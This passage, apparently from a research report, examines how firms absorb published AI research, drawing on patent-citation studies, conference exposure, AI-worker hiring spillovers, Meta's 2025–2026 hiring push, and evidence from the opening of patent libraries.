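The training also became unstable. The loss, the measure of error that training should reduce, occasionally shot up. The engineers could usually recover by going back to an earlier checkpoint and lowering the learning rate, and they worked out from two internal measurements which checkpoints were safe. They also tried a different optimizer, but training soon stopped making progress, so they switched back. According to *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026), Google's PaLM model had about twenty such spikes, and its engineers dealt with them differently, by restarting from an earlier checkpoint and skipping some of the training data.

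Teague also took notes on a talk by Susan Zhang, one of the engineers on OPT-175B. Five engineers had about 1,000 GPUs for three months, and they calculated that the model needed 33 days of continuous training. They spent the first month on about ten false starts. Many of the problems were hard to reproduce on smaller models, so the team couldn't practise solving them there first, and it made most decisions by debate rather than systematic experiment. An organization therefore needs engineers with good judgment as well as money for computing, since a team without that judgment could use up its whole computing budget on a run that never recovers.

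Hardware still fails in more recent projects. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes a run on 480 GPUs that stopped whenever any one GPU failed, and hardware problems occurred almost every week. The team kept four spare machines ready. But engineers have turned some of this know-how into software. *HLAT* (2024) reports a trial run on Amazon's own chips in which the system was up 77.83 percent of the time. In the main run, software replaced faulty machines and restarted training automatically, and the system was up 98.81 percent of the time.

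Other lessons are now taught in class. Argonne National Laboratory's *Pretraining LLMs* (2026) teaches people who know supercomputers but not language models how to keep a large training run going, using advice from the laboratory's own runs. Newcomers can therefore avoid some of the mistakes that Meta's engineers made. However, full logbooks are still rare, as *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) notes.

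### Fitting the method to the organization's data and product

R1's method depends on a program that can check whether answers are right. Even in mathematics, programs make mistakes when they compare formulas, so Yu and colleagues had a language model rewrite the questions to have whole-number answers. For example, it changed a question whose answer was 11 − 2√6 so that the answer became 11 + 2 + 6 = 19.

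The transcription company would need thousands of calls matched to correct bills, a separate set of realistic calls for testing, and a program that accepts "forty-two fifty" as $42.50 but detects when the customer disputes the charge. Its own staff are better placed to supply these than the researchers who invented the method. If the staff get these wrong, the model will score well in training but give customers the wrong amounts. The ByteDance team found that the reward at the end of training often had little relation to accuracy on questions the model hadn't trained on. They expected the method to transfer easily to other tasks, but tested it only on mathematics.

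The method also has to suit the organization's computers. Argonne's supercomputer Aurora doesn't use Nvidia's chips, so the course teaches people to write code without CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. Control over the machines matters too. Lockwood's notes on Meta's research clusters, *Revisiting reliability in large scale machine learning research clusters*, describe health checks that run every five minutes and feed into the system that assigns jobs to machines. Setting this up is easier for Meta, which runs its own facilities, than for a laboratory that rents them.

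### Why machine learning is easier to absorb than a laser

A program can be copied exactly, unlike a laser. One British group built what it believed was a perfect copy of a working TEA laser, couldn't explain why the copy failed, and gave up. The nine PPO details were all in OpenAI's public code, so anyone who ran that code benefited from them without knowing they existed. The ByteDance team built on an open framework and then released its own code and data, so the next team can start from 50 percent instead of 30.

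Standard libraries also reduce the work an organization must do to absorb a result. Raff had a higher success rate replicating papers that needed a GPU than he had overall, and he suspected this was because libraries such as PyTorch had made GPUs easy to use. At the 2022 workshop, Boris Dayma described building the image generator Craiyon from public data, models and code. According to Teague, the project took three weeks, including three days of training. When Dayma later resumed training to improve the model, he ran into new problems, including overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples too closely and does worse on new ones.

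A team can use a common benchmark to measure how far its result is from the published one, as with DeepSeek's 47 percent. Raff found that papers with more tables were more likely to replicate, perhaps because a table gives the reader exact numbers to aim for.

Being able to repeat experiments at low cost may matter most, because it can replace contact with the inventors. According to one of Collins's interviewees, the larger lasers worked perhaps one day in five, and nobody could predict which. By contrast, a machine learning team can change one setting, train again and compare the scores, as Engstrom and colleagues did hundreds of times. This lets a team rediscover details missing from the paper. The advantage shrinks as models grow, since few organizations can afford to repeat a two-month run on 992 GPUs.

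Code helps only when authors share it, and *Position* still names unreleased code or data as the more prominent obstacle to reproducing results. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* has introduced checklists, badges for papers that share code or data, and reports by independent teams that tried to reproduce a result. These measures make published results easier to check, but a company with different data, chips and customers will still have to change the code, so it needs people who can tell which parts are safe to change.

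## Which firms learn from published AI and computer science research?

If the transcription company used a published method to cut its computing costs, outsiders might never find out. Economists who study which firms learn from research, across thousands of companies, therefore have to rely on indirect evidence, most often citations to scientific papers in the companies' patents.

### Patents that cite papers

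Patents list earlier work relevant to the invention, often including scientific papers. When a company's patent cites a paper, economists usually infer that the company used the paper's ideas or similar ones. Researchers can do this for millions of patents at once because patent databases record who filed each patent, when, and what it cites.

*Like Stars* (Baruffaldi and Poege, 2024), a study of how firms learn at computer science conferences, gives two reasons for trusting patents' citations to scientific papers as a measure of that learning. Michael Roach and Wesley Cohen found that these citations correspond well with managers' own reports of how they use public research. Other work suggests that the citations reflect what inventors know of the academic literature, even though lawyers and patent examiners also add citations, sometimes to work the inventor never saw.

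Jee and Sohn (2023), in *A firm's creation of proprietary knowledge linked to the knowledge spilled over*, found that examiners had added only about 1 percent of the citations from patents to AI papers in their data, so examiner-added citations seem to be a minor problem. That figure excludes citations added by a company's own lawyers. They also found that about 19 percent of the citations pointed to a paper that on its own called the invention's novelty into question, and an inventor may come across such a paper only after finishing the work.

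A bigger problem is that much of what companies learn never appears in a patent. They can keep the details of how they adapted an AI method as trade secrets and protect source code by copyright. According to Jee and Sohn, IBM publishes a great deal of AI research and holds many AI patents but doesn't disclose the key knowledge behind its Watson platform. If the transcription company cut its costs but filed no patents, it would look as if it had learned nothing. *Interpreting Paper-to-Patent Citations in AI-Related PMC Articles* (2026), which studies papers that cite patents, calls citation measures in general "selective and incomplete traces" of how knowledge moves.

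Some firms patent almost everything and others almost nothing, so a simple count of patent citations to research papers would make firms that patent heavily seem to learn more from research. These citations are more reliable for comparing how one firm uses different papers.

### What happens when a firm meets a paper's authors

Baruffaldi and Poege asked whether a firm was more likely to cite a paper in its patents over the next five years if the authors had presented it at a conference where the firm took part. Their data covered 6,846 computer science conferences held between 1996 and 2010, with 559,127 papers and 4,800 firms that presented papers or sponsored conferences.

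Because people choose which conferences to attend, comparing a firm's citations to papers at its conferences with its citations to papers elsewhere can mislead. A speech company and a speech researcher may attend the same event because they already follow each other's work, so the company might have cited the paper anyway. Baruffaldi and Poege reduced this problem by matching each conference with up to two others from the same year and subfield, of similar size and quality. The resulting data covered 7.6 million combinations of firm, conference and paper, though matching can't remove unrecorded differences.

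The researchers therefore used an instrumental variable, which affects whether a firm is exposed to a paper but has no other effect on whether the firm cites it. Their variable was whether a direct flight connected the authors' region with the conference venue. If two papers are equally relevant, the one whose authors can fly direct is more likely to be presented there. Airlines don't schedule flights based on firms' future patents, so if firms cite papers from connected regions more often, the most likely reason is that they encountered more of those papers at the conference.

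To get the effect of exposure, one divides the flight's effect on citations by its effect on attendance:

effect of exposure = (change in citation rate) / (change in attendance rate)

A direct flight raised the chance that a paper was at the firm's conference by 6.9 percentage points. The final estimate implies that it also raised the chance that the firm cited the paper in a patent by about 0.021 points. Across 100,000 pairs of a firm and a paper, that would mean about 6,900 more papers at the firms' conferences and about 21 more cited. A paper's presence at the conference would therefore raise the chance that the firm cites it by about 21 in 6,900, or 0.30 percentage points.

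This effect is large compared with the average chance of a citation in the sample, which was 0.17 percent, but firms still cited almost none of the papers they encountered. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.07 to 0.54 percentage points. An ordinary regression that did not use the flights gave an estimate of 0.12 percentage points.

The method fails if flights affect citations in some other way. For example, a firm close to the venue may also have good connections to the authors' city. Baruffaldi and Poege adjusted for every pairing of a firm with an authors' region, which removes the effect of any lasting closeness between the two. The estimate applies only to papers whose authors' choice of venue depended on travel. The instrument gave a larger effect than the ordinary regression, and one explanation Baruffaldi and Poege offer is that authors who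 choose venues this way may be hard to meet elsewhere.

### Firms that contribute little learn little

The effect depended heavily on how the firm took part. The table shows the estimated percentage-point increase in the chance of citing a paper, for all firms and for the 50 firms with the most scientists each year.

| Firm's role at the conference | All firms | 50 largest by scientists |
|---|---|---|
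| One paper, no sponsorship | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| Two to four papers, no sponsorship | 0.87 | 1.22 |
| Five or more papers, no sponsorship | 1.97 | 2.42 |
| Sponsorship only | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| At least one paper and sponsorship | 2.98 | 3.23 |

None of the estimates for a single paper or for sponsorship alone differs significantly from zero, even among the 50 largest firms. This suggests that a firm can employ hundreds of capable scientists and still get little from a conference in which it barely participates.

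Baruffaldi and Poege think reputation explains much of this, because scientists have limited time at a conference and spend it with people whose work they know. In interviews at two conferences in 2018 and 2019, company staff said they reviewed their own papers internally to protect the firm's reputation, and that sponsoring a conference without sending scientists worked less well.

Absorptive capacity offers another explanation. A firm probably sends its papers to conferences on the subjects it knows best, so a firm with five papers may have deep expertise in the material that others are presenting. Baruffaldi and Poege can't rule this out because, although the flights make the authors' attendance close to random, each firm still chose how many papers to send. The evidence that exposure increases use is therefore much stronger than the evidence that greater effort by the firm increases it.

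On either explanation, the gains go mostly to firms that are already prominent. The effect was larger for firms that employed more scientists and for firms whose own research resembled the paper. It was also larger when the paper's authors had published more at top conferences. About 10 percent of the firms accounted for 90 percent of all corporate papers and sponsorships. In 2017, Google had 75 papers by 86 of its scientists at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and paid $40,000 as a sponsor. Baruffaldi and Poege estimate that taking part cost Google about $260,000 in total, assuming half the scientists attended and excluding the cost of the research.

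Meeting scientists also made firms more likely to cite the scientists' earlier papers, which were already public. Firms then wrote more papers with the scientists they had met, and the most involved firms hired more of them. So in computer science, as among the laser builders Collins studied, personal contact changed how people used published information.

One limitation is that the data exclude people who only bought a ticket, although firms based near the venue, which could attend most cheaply, showed smaller effects. Another is that the data cover conferences only through 2010, before sharing code and trained models became routine in machine learning, and contact with authors may matter less when a firm can run their code.

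It is also unclear whether firms pay more attention to papers from other companies. Baruffaldi and Poege suggest that rivals' research may attract special attention, citing Michaël Bikard's 2018 study of how a discovery's institutional origin affects inventors' attention to it. Their own estimate was in that direction but only weakly significant, and it lost significance once they controlled for other author characteristics.

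### Why firms publish, and what they get back

Firms may publish partly because they need papers of their own to learn from other people's. Jee and Sohn review several other reasons. In a 1990 article on why firms pay for basic research, Nathan Rosenberg pointed to the need to attract top researchers and stay in touch with universities. Philipp Hartmann and Joachim Henkel argued in 2020 that firms publish AI research because they own large amounts of data and so stand to benefit most when the field advances. The transcription company, for example, has millions of recorded calls, so it gains more than a competitor with no recordings when anyone invents a better way to train speech models. Publishing an idea can also prevent anyone else from patenting it.

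Jee and Sohn studied whether a firm that publishes research benefits when outsiders build on it. They took 5,835 papers that 86 listed companies had published at leading AI venues between 2006 and 2016. For each paper, they collected the later papers that cited it, then looked for patent applications, up to 2017, that cited any of those later papers. Suppose a company publishes a new training method, a university group improves it, and the company then files a patent that cites the university's paper. Jee and Sohn count this as the company learning from a response to its own publication, and they count a patent by anyone else that cites the same university paper as learning by outsiders.

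They analyzed the timing of these patents with a Cox regression, which models the rate at which an event happens:

λ(t) = λ₀(t) × exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

Here λ(t) is the rate of patenting at time t, and λ₀(t) is a baseline rate that can rise and fall in any pattern. The x's are characteristics of the pool, the paper and the firm. When an x rises by one unit, the rate is multiplied by exp(b), where b is that x's coefficient. A coefficient of 0.0228 means the rate is exp(0.0228) = 1.023 times as high, or 2.3 percent higher.

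| Characteristic of the pool | Coefficient for the publishing firm | Coefficient for outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Number of citing papers | 0.0228 | 0.0068 |
| Similarity to the original paper (0 to 1) | 2.28 | 1.08 |
| Share of papers with a company author (0 to 1) | 0.24 | 0.18 |

Ten more papers in the pool were associated with a 26 percent higher rate of patenting by the publishing firm and a 7 percent higher rate by outsiders. When the pool's topics were 0.1 closer to those of the original paper, the firm's rate was 26 percent higher and the outsiders' rate was 11 percent higher. In both cases, the difference between the firm and outsiders is statistically significant. The share of company papers had no clear association with either group's patenting in the full model.

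If prior related knowledge helps, the firm that wrote a paper should understand follow-up work better than most firms do, especially when that work stays close to the original topic.

But outsiders filed 5,533 linked patent applications, while the publishing firms filed 146. For a paper with an average pool, the coefficients imply that the publishing firm patents at about 8 percent of the rate of all outsiders combined. That is a respectable rate for one company, but outsiders still do nearly all the patenting that follows a firm's paper.

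The regression also can't show that a larger pool causes more patents, because an important paper will attract both and Jee and Sohn had no direct measure of a paper's quality. They defined the pool as all the papers in their collection that cited the original, which would include the firm's own follow-up papers, so part of the firm's stronger tie may come from the firm building on its own work. Every company in the sample sponsored a leading AI conference, so the results compare prominent firms with everyone else and provide little evidence about small companies trying to catch up.

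### When rivals do the learning

A firm that publishes research to keep up with its field also helps competitors keep up. In *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research*, Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2021) found that American companies do more research when they use it in their own inventions and less when rivals use it. According to their 2020 draft, the data covered 800,000 publications by listed American companies between 1980 and 2015 and the patents that cited them. Both the companies and their rivals became more likely to cite corporate science over those years, but rivals' citations grew faster.

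Both responses fit Cohen and Levinthal's model. Arora and colleagues expect companies to shift their R&D budgets from research to development as they become more sensitive to rivals' use of their science. A firm that did this would save money on research that helps its competitors, but it might also reduce its own ability to learn. Their study doesn't estimate how large that reduction would be, because it measures what happens to a firm's findings after publication.

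History also gives some reason to doubt that firms do research mainly to learn. In *The Rise of Scientific Research in Corporate America*, Arora, Belenzon and colleagues found that corporate research in the United States emerged while American universities were behind the world's scientific frontier. They argue that companies invested in research in the 1920s to compensate for this weakness. If firms did research mainly to learn, one would expect corporate laboratories to appear first where universities had the most to teach.

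This is a good objection to the idea that absorptive capacity explains why corporate research began, but a weaker one to the idea that research helps firms learn. American laboratories could have used their expertise to follow European science even if they were founded for another purpose.

### Do industry researchers read only each other?

If prominent firms learn mostly from prominent scientists, industry research might come to build mainly on other industry research. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues, 2025) sorted 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences by the funders they acknowledged. Between 2018 and 2022, about 10 percent had industry funding. The share of their citations going to other industry-funded papers was about 2 percentage points higher than the average across all funding groups.

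Gnewuch and colleagues describe industry-funded work as increasingly insular, though they call the insularity moderate. The 2 points are an average and don't show a trend. Citations in papers with public or nonprofit funding, and in papers with no funding, were skewed even more toward their own group. People who share topics, methods and collaborators tend to cite each other, and funding groups may simply overlap with these networks.

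The study also provides little evidence about what companies learn. It counts a university group with a Google grant as industry-funded, and it cannot detect when a company engineer uses an unfunded paper's method in a product. Industry-funded papers do cite slightly newer work, averaging 4.8 years old compared with 5.0 for unfunded papers. This is consistent with firms following new research closely, but the gap is only about three months.

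### Firms outside the technology industry

The conference data and the AI publishing data both cover firms that do computer science themselves, but AI has also reached firms that don't. *Measuring artificial intelligence* (2022) notes that AI methods remained mostly within computer science in the early 1990s, but that in the decade before the study, most patents that referred to these methods were in other fields.

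For *AI-Absorbing Innovation*, Morse and Nain (2026) searched 8.4 million US patents granted between 1979 and 2024 for patents outside information technology that cited an AI patent. They found about 300,000. In the last two years of the data, these patents made up about 10 percent of the patents outside information technology that went to US firms. One example is a 2021 microsurgery device that isolates and magnifies the area the surgeon needs to see. Its inventors built on facial-recognition patents from 2012 and 2014.

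Morse and Nain's findings on patents that cite AI are the best evidence here that firms can benefit from AI without being at its frontier. The maker of a surgical device needs to know a lot about surgery and enough about image recognition to see that it would help. Investors seem to value this combination of knowledge, since the patents that cited AI were worth about 0.4 percent more than comparable ones. Firms with more of these patents also grew faster, and a one-standard-deviation increase in their share of a firm's patents was associated with about 0.23 percent more employment per year over five years. The growth came through higher output, and Morse and Nain found no significant effect on productivity.

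However, these patents cite other patents, which describe inventions already developed from research. Cohen and Levinthal expected knowledge to spread more easily in that form than as a research paper. In a given year, only about 7 percent of listed companies outside the technology sector had a patent citing an AI patent, as did nearly 20 percent of those that had patented in the previous five years. These figures don't count AI use by companies that patented nothing.

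Morse and Nain recognize that absorptive capacity could explain which firms succeed, because firms with more knowledge may be better at spotting uses for AI and would have grown anyway. They tried to remove this effect by using the number of AI patents that universities and federal laboratories near the firm's inventors had received over the previous five years as an instrumental variable. The estimated employment effect became about ten times larger.

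Such a large jump is a reason for caution. The method works only if nearby laboratories affect a firm's employment solely through the AI in its inventions. But universities also produce graduates and inventions that startups can use, and both could help local firms grow. The first step of the calculation is easier to interpret. The amount of AI work nearby strongly predicted how much AI a firm used in its own inventions, even though anyone can read patents from anywhere.

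### Whether a firm's field is ready

A firm may have good AI staff and still find little published work it can apply. Zeng, Wang and Sun (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Domain AI Readiness, and Firm Productivity*, studied this possibility in more than 3,000 listed Chinese companies from 2016 to 2022. They rated a technical field as more "ready" for AI the more often its patents also carried an AI classification. Each firm's readiness was the average for the fields in which it patented. They measured the firm's AI capability separately, by adding up how often its annual reports mentioned AI, the share of its job advertisements that asked for AI skills, and the value of its AI assets.

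AI capability was associated with higher productivity mainly in fields that were ready. In fields with no readiness, firms with more AI capability tended to be less productive the following year. The effects were small. Among firms with equal AI capability, those in the readiest fields had labor productivity 3 percent of a standard deviation higher than those in the least ready fields.

Readiness could appear to matter because better-run firms move into promising fields. To check, Zeng and colleagues separated changes in the fields themselves from changes in where each firm patented. Only changes in the fields made AI capability more valuable. They also found that when research institutions filed more AI patents in a field, companies filed more there over the following three years. Patents by individual inventors had no such effect, which makes it less likely that companies were just following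 a general rise in AI patenting. But companies and research institutions may both have responded to the same opportunities, with the institutions responding first.

When Zeng and colleagues used local government policies promoting AI as an instrument for firms' capability, the estimates became 10 to 20 times larger. They conclude that ordinary regressions understate the true effects. However, the subsidies and tax breaks in these policies may also have raised productivity in other ways. Zeng and colleagues found no link between the policies and productivity among firms without AI staff or assets. This counts against the alternative explanation, although a subsidy aimed at AI users would not have reached those firms.

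In the original theory, a firm's capacity depends mostly on its own earlier work. These results suggest that it also depends on whether other people have already worked out how to use AI on the firm's kind of problem. A steelmaker could hire excellent machine learning engineers and still have to adapt AI to its problems itself, whereas researchers have already done this for drug companies.

Zeng and colleagues advise firms in unready fields to wait. A firm that keeps no specialists while it waits risks lockout, but the study can't show how serious that risk is, because it measures productivity one year after the investment and doesn't track whether firms that waited later caught up. Its index combines staff, assets and stated strategy, so it can't distinguish a company that installs AI throughout its factories from one that employs three people to read the papers. The second company could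 wait at little cost and still know when to invest.

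## Can an organization hire the capacity instead of building it?

A company that has fallen behind could try to escape lockout by hiring people who already know the field. Cohen and Levinthal thought this option, like paying consultants or buying other companies, had limited effectiveness because the new expertise has to fit in with the rest of what the firm does. To improve a product, somebody has to understand both the science and the firm's own needs, procedures and outside relationships. A newcomer who knows the science can learn about the firm only by working there.

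As evidence, they cited a 1982 study by Lee and Allen, which found that new technical staff took a long time to integrate, especially those who worked on products and manufacturing processes. They also thought a firm needs its own competent specialists before it can make good use of new ones. If the transcription company hires a speech scientist from a leading laboratory, she may know how to train a model on noisy audio but not which customers' recordings she is allowed to use or who can approve a change to the live system.

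Their argument applies less to work that is separate from a firm's other activities. Training a general-purpose language model depends much less on a company's existing products than redesigning its billing system does, so AI laboratories should be able to buy capacity more easily than most firms can.

### Following AI workers from firm to firm

To find out whether firms gain from other firms' AI work when they hire their staff, Wang, Feng and Sun (2025), in *AI Spillover is Different*, used 460 million US job records from 2010 to 2023. They searched job titles and descriptions for terms such as "machine learning", which gave them about 1.2 million AI workers, and traced these workers' moves among more than 16,000 companies. For each of 3,502 listed firms, they then calculated an "AI pool":

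AI pool = Σ pᵢ × (AI workers at firm i / all workers at firm i)

Here pᵢ is the share of the firm's AI hires over the past five years that came from firm i. Suppose the transcription company hires four people from a laboratory where 20 percent of the staff work on AI and one from a bank where 1 percent do. Its pool is 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.162. The pool would be the same if it hired 40 people from the laboratory and 10 from the bank, because it measures where the hires came from, not how many there were.

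Wang and colleagues compared firms' sales, adjusting for capital, materials and the number of AI and other workers. The coefficient on the pool was 0.005, so a firm with twice the pool sold about 0.35 percent more with the same inputs. When they added a similar pool for other information technology (IT) workers, the coefficient fell to 0.002, or about 0.14 percent more sales for twice the pool. They consider the effect large given that AI workers were only about 0.2 percent of the workforce. They estimate that, relative to the number of workers, it was two to three times the spillover from traditional IT.

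But the pool was zero in 86 percent of the yearly observations. The estimate probably depends heavily on the difference between firms that had recently hired an AI worker from elsewhere and firms that hadn't, so it is a poor guide to what a firm gains by hiring from a better source.

Wang and colleagues also found that the gain depended on how the workers' previous employers were organized. They measured whether those employers had flat hierarchies and whether they used the "lean startup" method, which relies on quick prototypes and experiments. Once they added either measure, the general AI pool no longer had a significant effect. When they included both, only flatness had a significant effect. They argue that an AI engineer in a flat, experimental firm deals with users, data and other departments, and learns from this how to make a model work in practice. Hires from such firms had held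 more roles at once and received larger pay rises when they moved. If this is right, some of the practical knowledge that Cohen and Levinthal thought was tied to one firm can move to another.

The measure of flatness is doubtful, though. Wang and colleagues define it as a firm's number of employees divided by its number of job levels. A company with 60,000 employees and 12 levels scores 5,000, while a start-up with 60 employees and 4 levels scores 15, so the measure mostly reflects size. In their summary statistics, the flatness pool also has a maximum of 12, which is the highest possible number of job levels. The regressions may have used the number of levels itself, in which case the result would favor hiring from taller hierarchies.

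### Good firms may simply hire good people

A well-run company may attract staff from leading AI employers and also sell more for reasons unrelated to what those people know. Wang and colleagues compared firms within the same industry but not each firm with its own past, because firms' sources of staff change too little over time. Lasting differences in management could therefore explain part of the result.

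They tried to address this with two instrumental variables. One was how strictly the states a firm hired from enforced non-compete agreements, which stop employees from moving to a competitor. The other was the average AI pool of the firms it hired from. Both gave slightly larger estimates, 0.007 and 0.008. But both instruments depend on which states and employers the firm recruits from. A company whose reputation lets it recruit from the best employers will have unusual values on both, so the instruments may reintroduce the problem they were meant to remove.

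Even a perfect instrument for hiring wouldn't show whether sales rise because of what the hires know or because of their general ability. AI-intensive employers choose able people, who raise sales wherever they go. To isolate the effect of knowledge, a study could compare people who left the same laboratory shortly before and shortly after it developed a particular method. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that conclusive causal evidence is hard to get. Their results are good evidence that where a firm's AI hires come from predicts its sales, but weaker evidence that knowledge is the reason. The researchers don't report whether hires helped more at firms that already had AI specialists, which would be the most direct test of Cohen and Levinthal's argument.

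### What students lose when professors leave

Companies hire many people trained at universities, and they have also hired professors. *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* (Gofman and Jin, 2024) examines what happened to students' start-ups after AI professors left for industry. According to the 2022 version of the article, 211 AI professors at North American universities left fully or partly for industry between 2004 and 2018. Of these, 149 joined companies and 62 founded start-ups. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind hired 22, more than any other company.

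Gofman and Jin then looked at 504 people who graduated from 84 universities between 2010 and 2018 and founded AI companies. They measured departures as a share of each university's AI faculty. When departures of tenured professors four to six years before graduation were one standard deviation higher, about 5 percent fewer graduates founded AI companies. The companies they founded raised about 20 percent, or $1.66 million, less in early funding. An average university produced two AI founders every three years, so a 5 percent drop means roughly one fewer founder in 30 years.

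Professors' departures one to three years before graduation had no significant effect. Most of these students had already enrolled by then and could have learned from the professor. All the students could read the same papers and use the same open-source software and online courses, so the professor's presence seems to have mattered. The effect of departures was larger for professors of deep learning, then the newest part of the field, and for students with a master's degree or doctorate.

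Gofman and Jin tested several other explanations. Departures did not reduce the number of new doctoral students with prestigious AI fellowships, which counts against the idea that the best students went elsewhere. Departures also did not affect start-ups in other areas of IT, which a general decline of the university would have affected. Finally, 87 percent of the founders started their companies in another city, and departures affected these founders more, which makes it less likely that the effect came from losing professors' introductions to local investors.

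However, a recommendation from a famous professor can help in any city. Investors may have given more money to students who had one even if those students knew no more than the others. The study is therefore stronger evidence that access to experts matters for start-ups than that the experts passed on knowledge missing from papers.

### Meta buys a team

Meta's recent history allows a rough comparison between reading about rivals' methods and hiring their staff. *Meta is reportedly scrambling ‘war rooms’ of engineers* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) describes how Meta reportedly set up four teams to study DeepSeek's work in January 2025, soon after the Chinese company released R1. Two of the teams were to work out how DeepSeek trained and ran its models so cheaply, so that Meta could do the same with Llama.

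Meta did use published ideas. Llama 4, which it released that April, had a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the model processes each piece of text. LeMagIT's *Llama 4* describes this design as influenced by DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen models. But Llama 4 disappointed users, and by July Meta still had no model that reasoned through problems step by step.

By then it had begun hiring. In June Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of the data company Scale AI and put its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new laboratory. Fortune (2025) published a memo in which Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, listed 11 researchers and engineers hired from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and elsewhere. They included Trapit Bansal, who had done early work at OpenAI on training models to reason, and Jack Rae, who had led the initial training of Google's Gemini. Joel Pobar came from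 Anthropic but had earlier spent 11 years at Meta, so he had the mix of outside and inside knowledge that Cohen and Levinthal thought firms needed. Fortune (2025) reported later in July that more than a dozen former OpenAI employees had joined within two months.

Zuckerberg's memo gave the new team "the next year or so" to reach the frontier. The team's first model, Muse Spark, came out about nine months later, in April 2026, and was Meta's first reasoning model. Meta said in *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) that it had rebuilt its initial training process and could match an earlier Llama 4 model with less than a tenth of the computing. According to The Decoder, the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that Muse Spark had closed the gap with the leading models in a single release but was weaker on tasks where a model acts as an agent.

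In September 2026, 14 months after the memo, Muse Spark 1.3 scored 62 on the same firm's overall index, behind only two Anthropic models (Wheatley, 2026, *Meta says it has caught up with Anthropic and OpenAI*). These independent scores matter because Meta admitted using special versions of Llama 4 to raise its published results (Kahn, 2026, *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*).

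In April, Williams (2026) doubted in *Meta is back in the LLM game after a year-long break* that money could buy skill in post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves. He suspected that Muse Spark's benchmark scores overstated its usefulness. The September score shows that the team kept improving, but because it is also a benchmark score, it can't fully resolve his doubt about usefulness.

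It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the new staff. Meta also planned to spend $64 billion to $72 billion on infrastructure in 2025, up from $28 billion in 2023, and it could keep reading its rivals' papers. Meta credits the gain in efficiency to changes in the model's design, the optimization method and the selection of data. People who had made such choices at OpenAI or Google probably knew of many unpublished experiments, including failed ones. But the comparison between hiring and reading is unequal, because Meta's engineers had only about five months with the R1 report before the memo, whereas the new team took nine months to release anything.

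Integration also took some effort. Meta cut more than 600 jobs from its AI division in October 2025, as Wang and colleagues note. In March 2026 it set up a separate engineering group to work alongside the new laboratory, which many people saw as Zuckerberg's way of not relying on the laboratory alone. Meta was still recruiting in August, when it hired a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, according to MediaPost's *Meta Hires Thinking Machines Lab Co-Founder For 'Superintelligence' Efforts* (2026).

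Meta's experience suggests that a company with thousands of processors and an experienced AI staff can buy much of what it still lacks in about a year. It is weak evidence about a company that has neither, which is the case that worried Cohen and Levinthal most. Few organizations could afford such hiring either, since some offers reportedly reached hundreds of millions of dollars per person. Others can now benefit from the result because in October 2026 Meta released the weights of a related model, described in Engadget's *Meta built a huge open-weight AI model for Macs* (2026), though users can't tell from the weights alone how Meta trained it.

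### When hiring looks like reading

Hiring makes it harder to measure what firms learn from publications. A researcher who changes employers may keep using a method she published earlier, and her new employer's patents may then cite her paper. The citation makes it look as if the company learned the method by reading.

Suppose 100 companies use a published method and cite the paper, and 30 of them had hired one of its authors. If those 30 would have hired the authors anyway, they would probably have had the method without the paper, so publication can explain at most 70 of the cases. If they found the authors through the paper, publication helped them, but only because they could afford to hire. Either way, a company that can only read the paper should expect less benefit than the count of 100 suggests.

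Both situations probably occur. Zuckerberg reportedly searched research papers and listed the most-cited authors as possible recruits, according to eWeek's *Meta’s New Superintelligence Division*. In Baruffaldi and Poege's conference study, the firms most involved in conferences also hired more of the scientists they met, so part of the rise in patent citations may have come through hiring. The outsiders who patented follow-up work in Jee and Sohn's data could also include companies that had hired the original authors.

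Conversely, some of the effect that Wang and colleagues attribute to hiring could come from reading papers. Firms with many AI workers may also publish more, and a company that hires from them may read their papers more closely.

Economists could separate what companies learn from a paper from what they learn by hiring people who know the method. They would match job records to patent citations and check whether a company employed one of the paper's authors, or an author's former colleague or student, before it first used the method. Excluding those companies would give a better estimate of what companies can learn from the paper alone. That estimate would probably understate the full effect of publication, because some companies need both the paper and a person who can explain it.

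## Who gains when closed knowledge is opened, or open knowledge is closed?

When a law or a war suddenly changes who can read something, it becomes easier to see how much reading alone helps. The change should make little difference if only organizations that could have produced a result can use it. If others can use it too, they should achieve more when access opens and less when it closes.

In 2001 Steve Lawrence found that computer science articles available free online had 336 percent more citations than articles that weren't. A comparison like this can't show whether free access caused the difference, because authors choose what to put online and may favor their best work. Economists have therefore looked for cases in which someone else made that choice.

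### Patent libraries

Before the internet, American inventors could search the full patent record only at the Patent Office or at one of 20 libraries, most of them in the industrial Midwest and on the East Coast. Between 1975 and 1997 the office added libraries until every state had one. *Disclosure and Subsequent Innovation* (Furman, Nagler and Watzinger, 2021) compared patenting within 15 miles of 45 new patent libraries with patenting around 267 libraries in the same states that held other government documents.

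In the five years after a library opened, local patenting rose by about 3.2 patents a year per 100,000 people relative to the comparison areas, or 18 percent. With other comparison groups, the increase ranged from 8 to 20 percent. Between 15 and 50 miles away the increase was smaller and not statistically significant, and from 50 to 100 miles there was none. The patents were already public before the library opened, so having to travel about an hour apparently kept people from using them.

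Libraries applied to join the program, which could bias the estimate if librarians applied because they expected a local boom. But patenting in the two groups followed similar paths before the openings, and the order of the openings looks haphazard. Honolulu and Big Rapids, Michigan, had patent libraries before San Francisco did, and some librarians said the annual training trip to Washington was part of the attraction. Libraries also had to provide staff trained to help visitors search, so the 18 percent is the combined effect of the documents and help in finding the right ones.

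The table shows who filed the extra patents. Furman and colleagues counted a firm as new if it filed its first patent no more than three years before the library opened.

| Who filed | Extra patents a year per 100,000 people | Increase over the group's average |
|---|---|---|
| New firms | 1.4 | 23% |
| Established firms | 1.8 | 16% |
| Firms with up to 20 earlier patents | 1.7 | 18% |
| Firms with more than 20 | 1.5 | 18% |
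| Lone inventors, first patent | 0.4 | 7% |
| Lone inventors who had patented before | 0.7 | 17% |
| New teams | 1.5 | 25% |
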